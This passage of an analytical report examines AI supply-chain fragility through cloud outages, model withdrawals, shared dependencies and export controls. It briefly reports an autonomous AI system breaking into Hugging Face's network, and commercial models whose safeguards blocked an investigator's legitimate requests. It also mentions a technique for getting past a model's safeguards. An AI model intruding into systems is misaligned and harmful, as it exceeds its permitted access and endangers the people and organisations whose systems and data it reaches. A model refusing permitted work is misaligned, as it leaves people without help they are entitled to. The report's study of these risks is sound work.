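The longest of the four outages began late on 19 October 2025 in us-east-1, AWS's region in Northern Virginia. A region is a group of data centres in one area that should keep working if other regions fail. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it started with the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use.

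Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One AWS program regularly plans which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program apply those plans. Each copy runs in a different set of data centres, so that losing one does no harm.

That night, one copy was running very late. It had checked at the start that its plan was current, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, another copy had already applied a newer plan. The late copy overwrote the new plan with the old one. The other copy's routine cleanup then deleted the old plan, along with every address in the entry. The spare copies were there to prevent an outage, but they made this one possible because two copies could make conflicting changes to the same entry.

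Engineers restored the addresses in 2 hours 37 minutes, but the outage lasted 14 and a half hours. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the system that starts new virtual servers lost contact with many of its machines. Once the addresses were restored, it tried to reconnect to all of them, but the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the retries made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. When new servers finally started, their network settings arrived late, so the equipment that spreads traffic across servers wrongly marked healthy ones as broken and removed them.

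Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout. An AI company with its models loaded could therefore have kept serving them, as long as it didn't need DynamoDB or extra servers for the morning's demand. Converge Digest reports that the outage affected more than 75 AWS services, including SageMaker, which customers use to build and run machine-learning models.

### Changes that reached every region

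Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, which checks customers' requests against their policies and usage limits. Google had rolled out new Service Control code one region at a time, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty part. That day, a policy with blank fields entered the system, which copied it worldwide within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again. Willison (2025) quotes Google's admission that the code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn new code on gradually.

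The slowest region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because Google had to restart the system gradually to avoid overloading it. The first public notice came about an hour late because the outage had also taken down the site for such notices, according to Google's report, as reproduced by its customer Ventrata.

Computing already running on Google Cloud was largely unaffected, BTW Media reports, much as at AWS. But CRN's *Cloudflare Blames Google Cloud For Mass Services Outages* lists Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models, among the affected products. Tech Architecture Stories' *What Caused Google Cloud's Massive June 2025 Outage* also lists Claude and OpenAI, though an account from Anthropic or OpenAI would be better evidence.

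Microsoft's outage on 29 October 2025 was in Azure Front Door, a worldwide network that carries traffic between users and applications. Microsoft attributed it to "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (InfoQ, 2025). According to Microsoft's account in The Stack, machines that received the bad settings dropped out of service, and their traffic overloaded the healthy ones. Engineers then restored the last settings known to work. The disruption lasted 8 hours 20 minutes, based on the times in IsDown's *Information* (2025). It is less clear which AI services stopped. A model on Azure could have been running normally while people who reached it through Front Door saw only errors.

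Cloudflare (2025) describes a similar failure on 18 November. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The software that reads the file had a limit of 200 entries and crashed when the file exceeded it. Cloudflare sends out a new version of the file every few minutes because bot operators change their tactics quickly, so the faulty version soon reached the whole network.

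At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and Cloudflare's network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too. Most traffic was flowing again after 3 hours 10 minutes. dbaplus Community's *Why Did Cloudflare's Global Outage Happen on Nov 18 2025?* lists ChatGPT among the services that people couldn't use.

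| Outage | What failed first | Duration | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Service Control | Up to 2 h 40 min for the central fault; longer for some products | Vertex AI had errors; running servers largely unaffected |
| AWS us-east-1, 19–20 October 2025 | DynamoDB's address entry | 14 h 32 min | SageMaker had errors; running servers unaffected |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Settings of the delivery network | 8 h 20 min | Unclear |
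| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | File for detecting bots | 3 h 10 min for most traffic; 5 h 46 min in all | ChatGPT reportedly unavailable |

Only the AWS outage stayed mostly within one region. Spreading work over ten Google regions would not have protected a customer on 12 June, because all ten received the same blank fields.

### The morning three chatbots failed

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed within the same few hours. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once. The table combines the companies' statements from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) with the times from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

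| Service | Began (UTC) | Ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

The Claude and Grok outages probably shared a cause. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is such a partner. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing in which Anthropic agrees to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing at the Colossus data centres in the Memphis area. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reports that Claude's users also received "overloaded" errors, as happens when a service loses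 servers while demand stays the same. But neither company had confirmed the connection when these reports appeared.

The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. Its outage started more than an hour later, and OpenAI had made a similar mistake on its own that summer. On 14 July, a change to its traffic routing sent too many users to too few servers and disrupted ChatGPT for 40 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026). ITPro reports that users on X suggested another cause, that people who had lost access to Claude and Grok switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, the failure spread between competitors with no supplier in common, because their customers treat them as substitutes.

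Coincidence is also more likely than it sounds. In January 2026, OpenAI reported 14 incidents lasting 44.8 hours in total, or 6% of the month, according to IsDown (2026), a service that collects status reports. At that rate, the chance of OpenAI having an incident at some point during an unrelated three-hour outage is about 11%. (All 14 were minor, so the chance of a serious one is lower.)

The same caution applies to a cluster of American outages in November 2026. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported that month that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked.

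### What a map of companies leaves out

Amazon is a single node on a map such as Cen and colleagues'. The outages show why that can mislead, and the toy network shows by how much. This version of the network keeps the quantities from the earlier loss calculation but divides Cloud 2 into two regions. All of Lab B's work runs in the east, and Cloud 2's half of Lab A's work runs in the west. Both regions use the same login service and the same storage. Cloud 1 is a separate company, but it keeps its customers' account records in Cloud 2's storage and can't operate without them.

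| What fails at Cloud 2 | Lab A's loss | Lab B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| West region | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| East region | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Login service | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Storage | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Cloud 2 as one node, the loss was 75%. That is right for the login service and wrong for the other three failures.

A case like the one in the last row occurred on 12 June 2025. Many Cloudflare products get their settings and login data from a storage service called Workers KV, part of which ran on another company's cloud. When that cloud failed, Workers KV and the products that relied on it, including Workers AI, which runs AI models for customers, went down for 2 hours 28 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025). The cloud was Google's, so a developer who had chosen Workers AI to avoid depending on Google would have depended on it anyway. Cloudflare, not its customers, had chosen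 this dependency, and TechTarget quotes the company as accepting that "we are ultimately responsible for our chosen dependencies".

Customers of the coding tool Cursor were in a similar position on 3 September 2026. 9to5Google reports that Cursor blamed its outage on outages at Grok and Claude. A list of suppliers would show these as competing models from two companies, but if both were running in Memphis, having the second gave little protection against a failure there.

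Hidden dependence also occurs within a single company. During the AWS outage, some customers of Amazon's Redshift database could not log in for about an hour and a half, wherever their data was stored. A defect made Redshift check their details with a service in Northern Virginia.

A large service can fail because of a small component that a list of model and accelerator suppliers would leave out. On 29 September 2026, Azure's version of OpenAI's models failed intermittently for almost six hours in its Sweden Central region. Microsoft Azure's *Azure status history* (2026) traces this to a service that looks up customers' account settings. A routine update had cleared the stored copies of those settings at the busiest time of day, so lookups rose to about 20 times the normal level. The lookup service ran out of network connections, automatic checks marked its machines as faulty, and the machines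 kept restarting.

More detail changes the scores from the earlier sections but doesn't always improve them. The toy network's two clouds have 25% and 75% of the market, which gives an HHI of 6,250. If the analyst counts Cloud 2's regions separately, the shares become 25%, 50% and 25%, and the HHI drops to 3,750. The lower figure is more accurate for a power cut in one region but misleading for a failure of the login service. Splitting Amazon into hundreds of services would also divide its links among them, so none might rank near the top by degree.

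A complete map isn't feasible, since DynamoDB alone keeps hundreds of thousands of address records. A practical map would show each provider's regions, the services that all its regions share, and any outside clouds that those services need. Customers could ask for this information before signing a contract. The regulators' lists of critical providers also lack this information because they name whole companies, and neither the EU's list nor the UK's includes Cloudflare.

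### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose two providers are each down 0.1% of the time, or 8 hours 46 minutes a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or about 32 seconds a year, so a customer who can use either seems to have almost no risk of losing service.

Now let p be the share of time each provider is down, and β the fraction of that downtime that comes from causes affecting both at once. Then

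time both are down ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers independent failures that happen to overlap. If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.0001, or almost 53 minutes of downtime a year, and the second adds 26 seconds.

| Share of failures that affect both | Time both are down per year |
|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes |
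| 10% | 53 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 23 minutes |

If even 1% of failures affect both providers, their joint downtime is 11 times what it would be if their failures were independent. Adding a third provider hardly helps if it has the same weakness. With independent failures, it would cut the time when all are down from 32 seconds a year to 0.03 seconds, but if a tenth of failures affect all three, that time stays at about 53 minutes a year. Money for a third provider might be better spent on finding out which weaknesses the first two share.

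Nobody has published a good estimate of β for AI services. An analyst could estimate it by collecting several years of incidents at two providers, finding those that overlapped, and reading the post-mortems to separate shared causes from coincidences. That last step is hard when a company attributes its failure only to an infrastructure issue, as one did after the September 2026 outage.

### Do central providers fail more often?

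AWS and Cloudflare have both had repeated outages. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that us-east-1 had a similar failure, also starting with DNS errors, four years before the October outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a 2015 DynamoDB failure in the same part of the country that also disrupted services depending on the database. ThousandEyes notes that Cloudflare had another outage 17 days after its November one.

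This record cannot show that central providers are less reliable than others, because it leaves out most of the others' failures. AWS promises a public post-mortem only for events with broad and significant effects. A small provider could fail every month without anyone but its customers writing about it.

Status pages are not much better for comparing providers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported 24 incidents totalling 88.8 hours, nearly twice OpenAI's total, while DeepSeek, Cohere and xAI reported none. IsDown warns against comparing the providers directly because they differ so much in size. Companies that reported no incidents may also just disclose fewer of their problems.

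Central providers could seem less reliable than smaller ones even if they were equally reliable. Suppose one cloud serves everyone, or ten clouds each serve a tenth of customers, and every cloud fails once a year for five hours. Each customer loses five hours a year in both cases, but the single cloud's failure affects everyone at once and makes headlines, while few people hear about the ten smaller failures.

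The single cloud can still do more harm overall, because many customers fail together when it goes down. For example, two hospitals that take each other's patients when their computers fail can manage separate outages but not a joint one. This concern would remain even if the big cloud failed half as often as its rivals.

To settle the question, someone outside the providers would have to send the same test requests to large and small providers every minute, record the share that failed, and combine this with the number of customers at each. Monitoring companies already do some of this. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), for example, draws on the company's own observations of the network. The measurements would also have to separate the layers, because a failed prompt, a login loop and a missing chat history can have different causes, as IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*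 observes.

An easier test would compare large and small regions of the same provider. Google Cloud (2026) publishes start times, end times and locations for the incidents it reports, such as the power failure that disrupted its London region for about six hours on 20 October 2026. If larger regions failed more often under the same reporting rules, that would be evidence that being central makes a service less reliable. For now, we know only that a central provider's failures hurt more people.

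### Hours instead of months

Measured by lost output, even the worst cloud outage of 2025 was small for any one customer. The AWS outage lasted 14 and a half hours, and a lab that lost all its computing for that long would lose as much output as one that ran with 10% less computing for six days. By comparison, the Renesas fire disrupted shipments for about four months, and the shortage of car chips lasted more than two years.

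These outages were short because nothing physical was broken. Cloudflare's engineers replaced a file with an older version, and Microsoft's restored earlier settings. If a fire destroyed a data centre full of accelerators, its owner would have to replace them while the memory and packaging they need are already scarce, so recovery would depend on the supply of chips.

Even an outage of a few hours disrupts work that needs an immediate answer, while other work can wait. A training run that saves its progress every hour loses at most an hour of work plus the length of the outage, but a customer-service system that is down all morning misses calls that it can't answer later.

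### Does a second cloud help?

After the AWS outage, engineers argued over whether customers should use several regions or leave the public cloud, according to another InfoQ (2025) report. Using several regions would have helped, because customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still read and change those copies, though updates to and from Virginia were delayed. A backup has to be with another company to protect against worldwide faults like Google's.

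The best evidence for using a second provider comes from Cloudflare. Workers KV originally stored its data with two providers so that it could survive losing one. Plushcap's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* recounts that this became difficult to run as usage grew, and that Cloudflare was temporarily relying on one provider when the June 2025 outage came. A working second provider would probably have prevented most of the damage, and Cloudflare redesigned the service soon afterwards. But the case also shows why firms give up their backups, which take extra work every day and are rarely needed.

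Moving users can take longer than the calculation above allows for. On 23 July 2026, network maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut off one of the regions that OpenAI uses. OpenAI (2026) reports that its engineers began shifting traffic away 65 minutes after the errors started, a delay longer than the 53 minutes of joint downtime calculated above for a whole year. The provider's automatic protection against attacks then blocked legitimate traffic in other regions, and full recovery took 6 hours 42 minutes. In a smaller failure four days earlier, engineers redirected traffic from a region where maintenance had disabled part of a login system, and OpenAI (2026) reports that the disruption lasted about an hour.

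In March 2026, a network problem disrupted two of Anthropic's Claude models. According to the company's statement in *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), moving the work to healthy infrastructure solved the problem, but the incident lasted almost ten hours.

A backup also needs spare capacity. Suppose a lab rents 20 units of computing from each of five clouds and its users need 90 of the 100. If one cloud fails, 80 units remain and 11% of requests go unanswered, even before automatic retries add to the load. To withstand the loss of one cloud, the lab must normally leave a fifth of its capacity idle, which is harder during a chip shortage. A lack of spare capacity may be why Claude failed in September 2026 even though Anthropic also rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Backup capacity as large as Anthropic's SpaceX contract would cost $15 billion a year at the same price.

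Using two clouds also doesn't help if users reach both through the same delivery network when that network fails. Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) explains that such networks replace many independent internet routes with one company's private system. During the Front Door and Cloudflare outages, customers needed another route to their servers that avoided the failed network.

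All this evidence comes from individual cases, mostly reported by the companies whose services failed. A better test would compare customers that had a second cloud with similar customers that didn't during a single outage, such as Google's. GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) reports that the software company, which runs on Google Cloud, was disrupted for 2 hours 56 minutes during that outage. GitLab would count as a customer without a second cloud if it had no working backup elsewhere. Customers whose backups worked that day are much harder to find because they had no outage to review.

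## What happens when a model or its host is withdrawn

Unlike a cloud outage, which engineers can repair, a model's withdrawal ends only if whoever withdrew it changes their mind. Until then, the model's users need a replacement, and the time they have to find one depends mainly on whether they reach the model through an API or run their own copy.

### Access can end, but copies stay

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off every customer. Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) reports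 that American export controls had until then mainly targeted chips and other hardware.

If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, Anthropic could have stopped offering downloads, but existing copies would have kept working and their owners could have passed them on.

The earlier formula for the loss from a failed supplier needs only small changes for a withdrawn model:

loss = share of output lost × (time to switch − notice)

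with a minimum of zero. Suppose half of a firm's work depends on a model, and the firm needs 30 days to choose, test and install another. With a week's notice, it loses half its output for 23 days, or 11.5 days of output. With a downloaded copy, it keeps using the old model until the new one is ready and loses nothing. The same model can therefore be a single point of failure for an API customer but not for someone who has downloaded it.

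Selling a closed model through several clouds doesn't solve this problem. Customers could also get Fable 5 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three needed Anthropic's permission to offer it, so the order ended access through them too. With an open-weight model, each hosting company has its own copy. If one host drops the model, its customers can move to another host that runs it, and they have much less to retest.

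A developer that offers a model through an API can watch how people use it and correct the model. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. The government had acted after learning of one such technique, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks it more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Every user got the filter as soon as the model returned. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, so an overseer has to find the problems before release.

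### How long customers waited

| Withdrawal | Notice | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.x models at Windsurf, June 2025 | Less than a week | Direct access to a newer Claude model after about six weeks |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | None | The model returned after 19 days with a stricter filter |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six months, later extended by about a month | Other models had replaced it after about seven months |

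Windsurf is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that when Anthropic reduced Windsurf's access to the Claude 3.x models at short notice, other companies could supply the models too, but not with enough capacity in time. Windsurf stopped giving its free users direct access to these models, let them connect their own Anthropic accounts instead, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

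*Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed the cut mainly to reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, and Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf instead. Within days, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that the change of owner mattered more than anything Windsurf did to find other sources of supply.

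*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) reports that the Fable 5 suspension lasted 19 days. The suspension probably did less harm than its scale suggests. Anthropic had released the model only three days before the order, so few customers could have built much around it, and all of the company's older models still worked. Suspending a model that had been on sale for a year would likely disrupt customers more. The restored model also differs slightly, because its new filter blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

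Some withdrawals depend on where a customer is or who owns it. In July 2024, OpenAI began blocking API traffic from mainland China after about two weeks' notice. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Chinese customers could switch to domestic models, some of them open-weight.

Developers also retire old models, usually with notice. But when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. GPT-5 was better on most tests, but people were used to how GPT-4o wrote.

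### Seven months at the Pentagon

The Pentagon is the only customer in the table's three cases that replaced the model completely. Anthropic's contract prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax those terms. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports.

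Hegseth allowed six months, which would have ended on 27 August. A memo of 6 March, which CBS News obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September. A nearly identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September. Unlike Windsurf, the Pentagon could extend its deadline, because it was the customer and Claude was still running on its systems.

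On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October, 220 days after Hegseth's announcement, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Paperwork took up some of that time. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into its own order of less than a page. Contractors then had to find out where they used Claude. Breaking Defense points out that this can be difficult because software companies build on one another's products. A contractor may have bought a program from one firm without knowing that it sends requests to Claude through another firm, just as Lab A in the toy network didn't know that its two clouds shared a foundry.

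The Pentagon had made the designation under two separate laws, and two courts reached different conclusions about it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures before her (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She ruled that the government could stop buying Claude but could not use the dispute to punish Anthropic more widely.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The department had to find that the exclusion was necessary to reduce the risk that someone would manipulate a system to "deny, disrupt" or otherwise interfere with its use, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these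 had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

By this reasoning, even a supplier that never withdraws its product can be a risk, because it might limit the product. Every developer that trains its models to refuse some requests can impose similar limits, so the argument could apply to many companies besides Anthropic.

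On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic eventually wins, agencies may have to undo some of the changes they hurried to make.

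### What takes the time

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a different model is simple. It takes longer to disconnect Claude from each piece of software that uses it, get security approval for the replacement, and retrain people. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months.

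Kahn also worries about mistakes just after the switch, when people still check for Claude's typical errors but the new model makes different ones. If staff catch 80 of every 100 errors the old model makes but only 50 of every 100 the new one makes, the number they miss per 100 rises from 20 to 50, even though the new model is no less accurate.

It is hard to tell how much the Pentagon lost by switching. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying there was no operational impact. Michael said that users of Maven, Palantir's data platform for the military, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Both men have an interest in describing the change as a success. An official told Vincent anonymously that work that took four hours on government systems took 20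 minutes with Claude at home. But the official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the difference in time doesn't show which model is better. A fair comparison would time the same staff on the same tasks before and after the switch and count the errors they missed.

The Pentagon used Claude mostly to summarise information, and Kahn described it as more like a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. An organisation whose agents have access to dozens of internal systems would have more to reconnect and retest, so it may need more than seven months.

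Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. Claude was for a long time the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the HHI there was 10,000. Across the whole market, model usage has one of the lowest HHIs in the chain, at about 1,150, which suggests that buyers have plenty of alternatives. A buyer's own HHI shows whether any of those alternatives are ready for it to use.

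### The main host of open models

Most developers of open-weight models publish them on Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) described it as a potential chokepoint for AI policy when the site hosted just over 300,000 models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million there.

Supply maps measure this dependence poorly. Hugging Face is one of the 36 seeds in the map by Cen and colleagues, but most of the people who depend on it would still be missing, because people who download a model don't sign a contract or issue a press release.

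If Hugging Face closed, models that people had already downloaded would keep running, but systems that download a model each time they start would fail at their next restart. The best-known models would soon reappear elsewhere, since thousands of people have copies, but obscure ones might be lost. Hugging Face is therefore a single point of failure mainly for new downloads and obscure models.

Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models from the labels that developers attach to them. A developer can fine-tune a base model by training it further, compress it to use less memory, or publish an adapter, a small add-on that changes its behaviour. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models over five generations. Eighteen descend directly from IBM's model, of which five are fine-tuned and thirteen are compressed. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tuned models.

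A descendant count shows how many models could inherit a defect, but not how many would stop working if the original were deleted. If IBM deleted its model, the fine-tuned and compressed versions would keep working because each contains a full set of parameters. Only adapters would still need the original. But if the original had a serious defect, all 146 descendants might have it too, and each developer would have to start again from a corrected version.

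Tracing those developers could be difficult. A third of the models on Hugging Face have no documentation page, and the pages get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next. Licences also tend to become more permissive with each generation, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. An overseer who relies on licence conditions to control how people use a model would gradually lose some of that control.

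In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of changes to public models. The company advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution and was still checking whether the breach had affected any customer data. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were involved.

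For most users, the incident meant a few minutes of work. It would have been far worse if someone had altered popular models, because Hugging Face could have replaced the files on its own servers but not the copies people had already downloaded.

The investigation also showed that an API can be working normally and still refuse a customer's legitimate requests. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruder's activity with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and it recommends that other companies have such a model ready. This is sensible advice for defenders, but it works only because nobody can force people who download a model to keep its safeguards, and overseers worry about that same lack of control.

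### Software that many models share

Companies that want to switch easily between models often use LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program send requests to many providers in the same format. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports more than 95 million downloads a month, though this overstates the number of users because automated systems download the package repeatedly.

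On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and access keys. PyPI, the index from which most Python programmers get their software, confirmed the compromise in its *Incident Report* (2026). According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the developers had checked and listed older versions by 27 March and released a clean new version on 30 March.

Going back to a safe version was quick, but anyone who had installed a bad version also had to replace the passwords and keys it might have stolen. A company with accounts at three model providers might have had to change the keys for all three, because the software it used to switch between them had access to every account.

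The usual rankings would not have put LiteLLM near the top. Free software has no revenue, so it adds nothing to an HHI based on sales, and its users rarely announce that they depend on it. In the 2025 talk, Cen illustrated the problem with a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small project that someone in Nebraska has maintained, without thanks, since 2003. A company can find such projects by listing all the software its systems use, including the packages that other packages need.

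### Failures that switching doesn't cure

Replacing a model helps only if the new one doesn't have the same fault. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for shared faults by measuring how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| | First set of models | Second set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 71 | 349 |
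| Number of questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

Related models agreed most. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which adds image recognition to a closely related text model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Someone who switched from one to the other to avoid a mistake would usually get the same mistake again.

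Buying from another company gives limited protection. In the larger set, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Pairs of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often, so better models are not necessarily better backups for one another. Kim and colleagues note that Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025 with a different measure of similarity.

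Shared errors matter for companies that use a second model to check the first. Suppose both models get the same 1,000 questions wrong. If each picked at random from three wrong answers, they would agree on about 333 questions, and their disagreement would expose the other 667 mistakes. If they agreed on 60% instead, 600 mistakes would go unnoticed.

Random guessing is an easy standard to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. The answer key may also be wrong, in which case two accurate models will both give the right answer and be marked as sharing an error. That could explain part of the rise in agreement among better models, and researchers could test it by having experts recheck the questions on which the best models agree.

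Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case good human recruiters would also have rejected many of them. But an applicant whom one model undervalues has less chance of being judged fairly elsewhere than the number of firms suggests.

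Shared errors can also reveal an undisclosed common origin. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) used patterns of wrong answers to sort models into families. In the data from Kim and colleagues, one model from Google and one from the software company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although neither company had announced any direct link. A buyer choosing a backup could run its current model and the candidate on a few thousand questions from its own work and compare their mistakes, without knowing how either company built its model.

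## How long control of a supply step lasts once it is used

The Pentagon could replace Claude in seven months because other companies already had comparable models. China has been unable to buy ASML's EUV machines since 2019 and still has no replacement. Analysts agree that a country can withhold such a product for years, but they disagree about whether doing so makes the next attempt less effective.

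One side holds that some steps are so hard to copy that denying a country access to them can hold it back for a very long time. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking equipment have kept SMIC, China's largest foundry, at a 7-nanometre process, and that Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, "has hit a ceiling it is struggling to break through" as a result. Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei's products to improve greatly by 2030, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*).

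Others argue that denying access gives rivals a reason to build substitutes. ORF Middle East, another think tank, points to China's EUV prototype as a sign that "sustained pressure may accelerate indigenous innovation rather than prevent it". Marciniak and NVIDIA made similar arguments earlier. A Chinese chipmaker that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to try a worse local one. Once the foreign machine is unavailable, the local toolmaker gains customers, experience and government money.

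### Deny now or save it for later

The two sides need to settle how hard the rival was already trying to copy the machine, because that affects how long denial lasts. The table shows how long it lasts at different levels of prior effort, assuming that copying the machine takes ten years of full effort and that denial always provokes full effort.

| Rival's effort before denial | When control ends if nobody uses it | Length of denial starting now | Length of denial starting in five years |
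|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 10 years | 10 years |
| Half | After 20 years | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Full | After 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |

In the top row, the supplier's control would last forever if it were never used, but using it ends it, so the supplier loses nothing by waiting. In the bottom row, the rival will have its own machine in ten years whatever the supplier does, so each year the supplier waits is one year less that it can deny the rival a machine.

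China was probably between these extremes. It set up a national fund to develop its chip industry in 2014, well before it lost access to EUV machines. But in 2022 its chipmakers still bought only about 10% of their equipment from domestic firms.

### Lithography machines

ASML's older immersion machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin film of water. They can make fairly advanced chips by exposing the same chip layer several times, though this is slower and more expensive than EUV. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs how the Netherlands and the United States restricted these machines, drawing on interviews with former officials of both governments.

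| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires export licences for ASML's most advanced immersion machines |
| October 2023 | The United States restricts some less advanced ones, even though they are made in the Netherlands |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts matching rules |
| December 2024 | The United States extends its controls to machines re-exported from other countries |

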